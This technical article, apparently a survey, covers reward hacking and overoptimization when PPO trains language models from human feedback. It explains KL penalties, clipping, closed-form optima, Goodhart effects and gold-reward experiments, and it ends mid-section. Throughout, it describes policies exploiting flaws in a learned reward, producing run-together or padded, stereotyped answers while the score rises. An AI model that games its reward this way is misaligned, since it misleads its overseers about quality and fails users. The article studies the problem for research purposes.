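# Reward hacking in PPO training of language models, and its links to hyperparameter sensitivity and compute cost

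## How PPO trains a language model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it improves a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard way to train language models on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a network learns to predict their comparisons, and PPO adjusts the language model so that the network scores its answers higher. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method that most later work starts from. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still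 calls PPO the de facto standard for language models, but it uses the name for every method with the same clipped loss, including the newer group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

PPO also has a reputation for exploiting flaws in the score, for runs that fail because one setting was slightly off, and for being expensive. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that PPO has to coordinate four models, that it is sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings a person chooses before training), and that the cost of trial and error keeps researchers away from RLHF. Whether these complaints share a cause depends on how the parts of the algorithm work together.

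### From demonstrations to a reward model

A pretrained language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This does not by itself make it answer questions helpfully, so the first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these demonstrations and to compare model outputs, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts.

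Training then uses two copies of the SFT model. One becomes the policy, the language model being trained, which is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The other stays frozen as the reference model, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from it.

The second stage builds the reward model. Judging two answers takes much less work than writing an ideal one, so OpenAI had its labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer swapped out: where there used to be probabilities for the next token, there is now a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such numbers to human choices:

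$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the answer that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that lost. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average surprise at the labelers' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

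This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. A more serious problem is that the data provide no direct evidence about answers unlike any that a labeler compared, though the reward model still scores them.

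Even on ordinary text, the reward model's score is a rough guide to human preference. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Its reward models picked the human-preferred summary in 63% of validation pairs at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion, though the validation set was hard because it included summaries from many models absent from the training data. PPO maximises this score, which is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people care about, which the score is meant to measure.

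### One round, in order

The third stage looks for a policy π that maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. InstructGPT's final version added a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, weighted by a coefficient γ that is unrelated to the γ used below.

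PPO works towards this target in rounds. InstructGPT used 512 prompts per round and 256,000 answers in all, which makes 500 rounds.

In each round, the current policy first samples an answer, called a rollout, for every prompt in the batch. The reward model then scores each answer. Reward-model training uses only the model's output at the token that marks the end of an answer. Huang and colleagues point out that an answer without that token therefore has no defined score, so they assign it −1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without rollouts), describes a harsher penalty of −10.

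Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO charges token by token. If T is the length of the answer and y_t its t-th token, the reward at that token is

$$R_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A token gets a penalty if the policy now favours it more than the reference model does, and a small bonus if the policy favours it less. Summing the log-ratios over each answer and averaging over many answers gives the KL divergence in the objective. In a logged example from Huang and colleagues, the last token of a summary receives the reward model's score of 4.5 and every other number in the row is a KL penalty, so all the information about quality comes at the last token.

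The algorithm then estimates advantages to determine which tokens deserve credit. Finally, it updates the policy and a value model that helps assign the credit. Training therefore has to hold four networks in memory (policy, reference, reward and value).

### Advantages, and what γ and λ do

The value model, also called the critic, reads a partial answer and predicts the reward still to come. If its prediction jumps after a certain token, that token did better than expected. Write s_t for the prompt plus the answer up to but not including token t, and V for the value model's prediction. The surprise at token t is

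$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the value model predicted 1.5 before a token and 1.9 after it, and the KL penalty was 0.013, then with γ = 1 the surprise is −0.013 + 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.387. It is positive, so the token was better than expected. After the last token there is no future reward to predict, so the real score is used instead.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

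$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The advantage estimates how much better the token did than expected. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains what the two parameters do. At λ = 0, only the immediate surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise but is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus V(s_t). Errors in the value model then no longer bias the update, but the noise is high because each token's estimate includes the effects of every random choice after it. Values in between trade bias against noise.

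The discount γ shrinks rewards that come later. In a problem with no natural discount, γ below 1 biases the estimate however accurate the value model is, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the value model is inaccurate. Language model training normally sets γ = 1, because γ = 0.99 would shrink the final score of a 500-token answer to 0.7% of its size at the first token.

λ is usually 0.95, so the value model's prediction error 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.6% in a token's advantage estimate. For the early tokens of a long answer, nearly all information about the final score therefore comes through the value model's intermediate predictions. If these are poor, the credit goes to the wrong tokens.

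The value model trains alongside the policy to minimize the squared difference between the return it predicted and the return that followed. InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of the reward model, and many later implementations also start it that way.

### The clipped update

A plain policy-gradient method takes one step on a batch of rollouts and throws the batch away. PPO gets several steps out of it. The danger is that the rollouts and their advantages describe the policy that wrote them, and with each step the policy has moved a little further from that. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps without a safeguard often made "destructively large policy updates". Their safeguard works on the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it:

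$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L^{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. The clip range ε is usually 0.2.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in the direction its advantage favours, but still allows corrections when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, a token might have had probability 0.20 at sampling and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.24, a ratio of 1.2. If the probability reaches 0.26 after a few steps, the ratio is 1.3 but the objective counts it as 1.2, so the token's own term neither pushes the probability higher nor pulls it back to 0.24. Updates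 for other tokens can still raise it further, because all tokens share the same network weights. If the advantage had been negative, the minimum in the formula would select the unclipped term at 0.26, and the gradient would keep pushing the probability down.

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping settings on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping it was −0.39, because on one task training made the policy far worse than random. The reward came directly from the simulator rather than from a learned model of human preferences, so an optimizer can evidently ruin a policy even when the reward is good.

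On the first step of every round, the policy has not changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can have an effect only from the second step on. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and took eight steps, while Huang and colleagues took four. The default setup in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* takes a single step per batch, so its ε of 0.2 has no effect under the standard definition of the ratio.

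### Two distances from two starting points

PPO for language models has two mechanisms that discourage the policy from changing too much, and they are often confused. Clipping discourages large changes from the previous policy, which generated the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run.

Clipping alone does not limit how far the policy drifts over many rounds. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.05 and each round raises it by 20%, just within a clip range of 0.2. After ten rounds, which is 2% of InstructGPT's run, its probability has grown by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, about 6.2, to 0.31. No single round exceeds the limit, because clipping measures each change from where the previous round ended. The KL penalty instead measures the change from the reference model. The log-ratio is 0.18 after one round and 1.82 after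 ten, so at β = 0.05 the penalty each time the policy uses this token rises from 0.009 to 0.091.

The mix-up comes partly from notation. As an alternative to clipping, Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, with coefficient β, that measures distance from the previous policy. After every round, they halved β if the policy had moved much less than a target distance and doubled it if the policy had moved much more. RLHF also uses β for its KL penalty, but measures distance from the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* prints the clipped ratio with the reference model in the denominator, which, read literally, would make the clip a cap on total drift from that model. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) follows the usual notation, with β on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy and the previous policy in the ratio's denominator.

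Clipping and the KL penalty also serve different purposes. Clipping keeps the policy close enough to its own recent rollouts for the advantage estimates to remain useful, which mainly guards against optimization errors. The KL penalty is mainly a guard against errors in the reward. According to Zheng and colleagues, it preserves variety in the answers and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. OpenAI added it to InstructGPT specifically to counter overoptimization of the reward model.

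Clipping limits the change in the policy only loosely, even within a single round. Qi and colleagues give two examples. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, inside the usual range, although 19% of all the probability at that position has moved to other tokens. When a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far outside the range, although hardly any probability has moved. The ratio of one sampled token is a noisy estimate of how much the whole distribution has shifted, and the noise is serious with vocabularies as large as a language model's. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that clipping does not constrain tokens that the policy did not sample. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio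 nor enforces any well-defined limit on divergence.

### The settings

The table gives the settings that come up again and again in reports of PPO's failures, with the values from three documented setups.

| Setting | What it controls | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates (policy and value model) | Size of each step; the two networks can have different rates | Policy: chosen by search; value model: 9×10⁻⁶, or 5×10⁻⁶ for the largest policy | 3×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
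| Batch size | Answers per round; larger batches give less noisy updates | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| Passes per batch | How often training reuses the same rollouts | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Clip range ε | Ratio beyond which a token earns no further credit in a round | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient β | Price of moving away from the reference model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.0325 |
| Discount γ | How much later rewards shrink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
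| GAE parameter λ | Reliance on the value model (low) or on the actual outcome (high) | — | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reward scaling | Zero point and spread of the rewards that PPO receives | Demonstrations average 0 | Demonstrations average 0; optional rescaling by the batch's spread | None |
| Sampling temperature | Randomness of the rollouts | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answer length | Maximum tokens per rollout | About 1,000 | 53 | 1,024 |

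These settings interact, so changing one may alter the effect of the others. Dividing the reward model's score by 2 changes the best achievable policy exactly as doubling β would, so a β from one project means little in another unless the two reward models' scores have a similar spread. The number of passes per batch affects how much ε matters, because the clip only takes effect from the second step on the same batch. With λ at 0.95, training on a long answer also relies more on the value model than training on a 53-token summary does.

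### Reward hacking, overoptimization and collapse

The literature uses these words loosely, and the loose usage hides a distinction that matters for diagnosis.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting flaws in that reward, while true quality stalls or falls. Overoptimization is a pattern in measurements in which true reward first rises and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Reward hacking is the natural explanation for this pattern, but the pattern alone does not show which flaw the policy is exploiting. Collapse is a training failure in which proxy reward and quality both drop sharply. It may follow reward hacking or result from a bad update unrelated to flaws in the reward.

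In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but these runs still ended with higher penalised reward. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun running whole sentences together without spaces.

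Zheng and colleagues use the name "pattern collapse" for what is overoptimization in the terms above. The name is misleading because the reward rose in their runs. Answers grew longer and more stereotyped, while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The training loss converged smoothly, and neither it nor the reward curve showed the problem. Collapse is visible on the reward curve, but to detect overoptimization someone has to read the answers or use a separate judge.

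### Where the trouble could come from

Liu and colleagues distinguish the penalised reward, which defines what the policy should become, from PPO, which is one practical way to approximate that policy. The distinction is easy to miss in a codebase where everything sits in one training loop. When a run goes wrong, the problem may be in the reward model, the penalised reward or PPO.

When PPO training goes wrong, the fault may lie in the reward, the objective or the optimizer. If the reward model scores bad answers highly, any method that pushes hard on that score should run into the same trouble, even one as simple as sampling many answers and keeping the top scorer. A better reward model should ease the problem. If β is too low, the policy that exactly maximises the objective is already a bad one, so improving the algorithm won't help. Optimizer failures come from PPO's clipping, its value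 model or its reuse of old rollouts. These failures can occur even when the reward is correct, as in the robot task without clipping, and they should go away when a different algorithm maximises the same objective.

The two bad summarisation runs show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether the optimizer, the reward model or β caused a failure. The optimizer appears to have worked, since PPO raised the penalised reward. The reward model is an obvious possible cause, since reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But a β of 0.05 also failed to hold the policy back, and a higher one might have. The runs differed by random seed, which affected both the reward models and the PPO training, so an unlucky reward model can't be distinguished from unlucky PPO training. Separating the causes takes experiments that change one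 of the three while holding the other two fixed, or that supply a true reward to check against.

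## What theory says about maximising an imperfect reward

A few lines of algebra give the exact maximiser of the penalised reward, so researchers can study the reward and β without running PPO.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For a single prompt x, the penalised reward of a policy π is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

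Since r equals β log e^{r/β}, both terms fit into one logarithm, that of π divided by π_ref·e^{r/β}. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Calling its sum Z(x) and dividing by it gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the penalised reward turns into

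$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the penalised reward rises only when π moves closer to π\*, and it is highest when π equals π\*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the full derivation, which works for any reward function. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network may only get near π\*.

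Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) also give the formula a Bayesian reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. On this view, choosing a target and approximating it are separate problems, and theory about π\* addresses only the first. They argue that the penalty matters even when the reward is flawless, because without it the maximiser puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer and loses the variety of the original model. They acknowledge that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

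### How β can act like a switch

Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers a and b to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two samples are equally likely but the worse one has the higher proxy reward, the optimum favours the worse one. Because β is inside an exponential, a modest change in β can change the ratio greatly.

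In a constructed example, only three answers are possible. The reference model gives the good answer with probability 0.30, the ordinary one with probability 0.699 and the exploit with probability 0.001. The reward model assigns them proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 8, while their true rewards are 2, 1 and −1. The proxy is therefore wrong only for the exploit, which the reference model produces about once in a thousand samples.

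| β | Good | Ordinary | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 1.31 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40.3% | 57.0% | 2.7% | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 42.0% | 4.25 | 0.47 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 7.98 | −0.99 | 6.88 |

At β = 2 the penalty works as intended, and the policy is slightly better than the reference model. At β = 0.5 the policy produces almost nothing but the exploit. Most of the change happens over a narrow range, with the exploit's share rising from 10% to 92% as β is halved from 1.4 to 0.7. The good answer starts out 300 times as likely as the exploit, a difference of 5.7 in natural log probability, and the exploit's proxy reward is 6 points higher. By the ratio formula, the exploit becomes more likely than the good answer once 6/β exceeds 5.7, which happens when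 β falls below about 1.05.

True reward peaks at about 1.36, near β = 2.5, and then falls while proxy reward keeps climbing. This is the pattern of overoptimization, and it occurs here without any optimizer.

The usual checks on a reward model would not detect this problem. Across the reference model's answers, this proxy has a correlation of 0.83 with true reward, and it correctly ranks 99.5% of pairs of different answers. Accuracy on ordinary text mainly reflects the scores of answers the reference model is likely to give, but when β is low, the optimum depends on the highest scores, even if the reference model rarely gives those answers.

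The values of β used in practice are much smaller than those in the table, though reward scales differ too. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward 2 points higher multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. At the optimum, an exploit's rarity in the reference model therefore offers little protection against it.

No value of β can separate an exploit from an honest answer with the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this for rewards from an automatic check, where every accepted answer earns 1. The exponential reward terms are then equal and cancel, so exploits make up the same share of the accepted answers to a prompt as they did in the reference model. Changing that share requires a reward that scores exploits and honest answers differently.

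### Why ordinary noise does not make true reward fall

Not every error in a reward is this destructive. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its mildest form, regressional Goodhart. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normal. Among answers with proxy reward x̂, the average true reward is

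$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the fraction is ½, so an answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better in true reward. The proxy overstates the gain in true reward, but there is still a gain. The same formula holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded instead of normally distributed.

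Putting these assumptions into the closed-form optimum gives the same result. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^{r/β} shifts its mean without changing its spread. True reward rises by Var(X)/β, proxy reward rises by (Var(X) + Var(Z))/β, and the KL divergence is (Var(X) + Var(Z))/(2β²). If both variances are 1 and β is 0.5, the KL divergence is 4 nats, proxy reward rises by 4, and true reward rises by 2. Lowering β further always raises true reward.

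A fall in true reward therefore needs some other cause, and Gao and colleagues saw such a fall in their experiments. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even after extra length stops improving quality. The exploit in the three-answer case works the same way, because the proxy is reliable on common answers but badly wrong on a rare one.

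### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when they are less rare. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(r>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves any proxy reward one cares to name while staying as close to the reference model as one likes. The construction is simple. Pick a high level t, and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. Those answers add at least about c points to the average, however high t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

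$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r>t)}$$

Suppose the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³, and c is 10. When t is 1,000, the policy must raise the probability of that event from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. When t is a million, it must raise the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, which requires 0.0003 nats. The gain is at least about 10 points in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, the required KL divergence would approach 10 nats as t grows.

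The KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed reward errors because the policy can answer almost exactly as the reference model does, which keeps the penalty close to zero, and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can gain almost no true reward over it. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which proxy reward is extremely high but true reward is no better than before training.

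The likelihood of this outcome depends on details that the theorem leaves open. These policies are one family among many with high penalised reward, and ordinary training with a fixed β may well produce a different policy with a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider the failure more likely when training adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Training can then raise proxy reward by making the rare exploits more extreme without increasing the KL divergence, and quality on the other answers becomes what it can give up with the least loss of reward. Capping the reward prevents this, but can distort the goal in tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks. Real answers also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and their scores are bounded. "Heavy-tailed" can therefore only mean that the scores follow such a distribution up to very large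 values.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would produce it with probability about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and the average score by about 0.02 points. On this evidence the tails are light, though a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible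 sequences.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, lowering β raises true reward without limit. If reward models have light tails, this seems to conflict with the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent, and that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad ones. In the three-answer case, for example, the worst answer has an error of 9 points and the others have none. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails and the public ones do not.

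Conditions weaker than independence may not be enough. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high score is still far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an extremely good answer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields middling answers.

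### What an error costs, and what averaging can fix

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, used the closed form to calculate exactly how much reward the optimum gains. Earlier work had described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers, who work at Apple, prove that it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\Big]$$

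The proof takes the logarithm of the formula for π\*, averages the result under each of the two policies and subtracts one average from the other. In the three-answer case at β = 1, the divergences are 2.29 and 0.65 nats, which add up to the 2.94 rise in proxy reward. For normal rewards, the expression reduces to the familiar square root. The expression also gives an upper limit for judging real algorithms, and PPO and GRPO fell well short of it in the team's own runs.

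A second formula is more useful for reward hacking, because it covers a reward other than the one in training. Writing r_true for the true reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r_{\text{true}},\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

True reward improves if it has a positive covariance with exp(proxy reward/β) across the reference model's answers. When β is large, the exponential is nearly linear in the proxy reward, so a positive correlation between proxy and true reward is enough. When β is small, the few answers with the highest proxy reward dominate the exponential, and only their true reward matters. In the three-answer case, the covariance is 0.05 at β = 2 and −0.83 at β = 1.

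Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the optimal policy for the proxy reward with the optimal policy for the true reward at the same β. An error of N points on an answer enters their formula as e^{N/β}. At β = 2, the 9-point error on the exploit gives a factor of 90 and lowers the true reward by 0.06 points. At β = 1 the factor is about 8,000 and the loss is 1.07 points, and at β = 0.5 the factor is 66 million and the loss is 2.75 points. Errors lower the true reward only when they differ between answers, because an equal error on every answer cancels.

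Pairwise comparisons do not always control those differences. Labelers may compare answers only within groups, for instance step-by-step answers with each other and direct answers with each other. The data then don't show how the groups compare. A reward model could add 1 point to every answer in one group and subtract 1 from every answer in the other without changing its training loss. At β = 0.05, this would multiply the odds of the first group over the second by e⁴⁰.

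The same paper also shows that, for bounded rewards, the loss of true reward is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference model's answers. The constant grows quickly as β falls. In the three-answer case, the root-mean-square error is only 0.28, but the bound at β = 1 is about 130 points. The actual loss is 1.07, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

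The guarantee does help explain why averaging several reward models works. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so four models halve it and a hundred cut it tenfold. This is a strong assumption, because reward models that learn from the same labelers may all overrate long answers, and averaging cannot remove a shared bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

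Their covariance formula can also forecast the gain before any training, using only the reference model's answers. About 1,000 answers per prompt were enough on their two tasks, though convergence was slower at small β. The forecast can miss rare exploits. In the three-answer case, a sample of 1,000 would contain no exploit 37% of the time, and the forecast would then predict steady improvement.

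### How the KL budget should grow with the data

A reward model with more training data should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much more. In their simplified setting, every possible answer has an independent normal true reward with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy that uses M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference model can gain at most

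$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of m independent normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the data cannot gain more than that. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

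The KL budget should therefore grow as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats. If we ignore p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward each small model could achieve on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest model, with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when that model's labels were noisy. For the two larger models, √(log M) fitted better. The results strongly support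 slow growth, but its exact form is less certain.

The theory explains why true reward might level off as the KL budget grows, but not why it might fall. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so excess KL budget is wasted but harmless. A trained reward model can give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar answers, so too large a budget may do more harm than the formula implies.

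### The optimum and the path to it

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They either kept the best of n answers or reweighted a fixed set of answers by the exponential of their scores, which approximates π\* directly. The other results above also describe policies but not how training finds them. They apply to PPO, GRPO or any other method to the extent that it comes close to maximising the same penalised reward.

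One experiment shows that the path taken during training can affect true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports runs that periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. Each stage multiplies the reference probabilities by another e^{r/β}, so after k stages the optimum should be the same as in a single run with the weaker coefficient β/k. Proxy reward ended up roughly in the range this predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. An analysis of the optimum can't explain that difference, because both procedures have the same optimum.

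PPO may also never reach the optimum. It learns only from answers that the policy samples, and InstructGPT's run sampled 256,000. If an exploit has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, a policy that stayed near its starting point would have about a 0.03% chance of producing it during a run of that length. Yet at β = 0.02, the optimal policy would produce the exploit far more often than good answers if its reward were just one point higher than theirs. PPO can reach such exploits gradually, through intermediate answers that also score well, but a run that stops early may produce a better policy than the optimum. With a flawed reward and a low β, a more effective optimizer could therefore make the results worse.

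## Experiments where the true reward is known

Testing whether true reward falls while proxy reward rises requires measuring both throughout training, and having people judge new answers at every step is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, then used PPO or best-of-n to maximise a proxy's score. Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Because the gold model can score any answer cheaply, the true reward can be measured at every point.

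The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues held out 10% of them for validation. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled the better one, so the labels contained no noise. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that this starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

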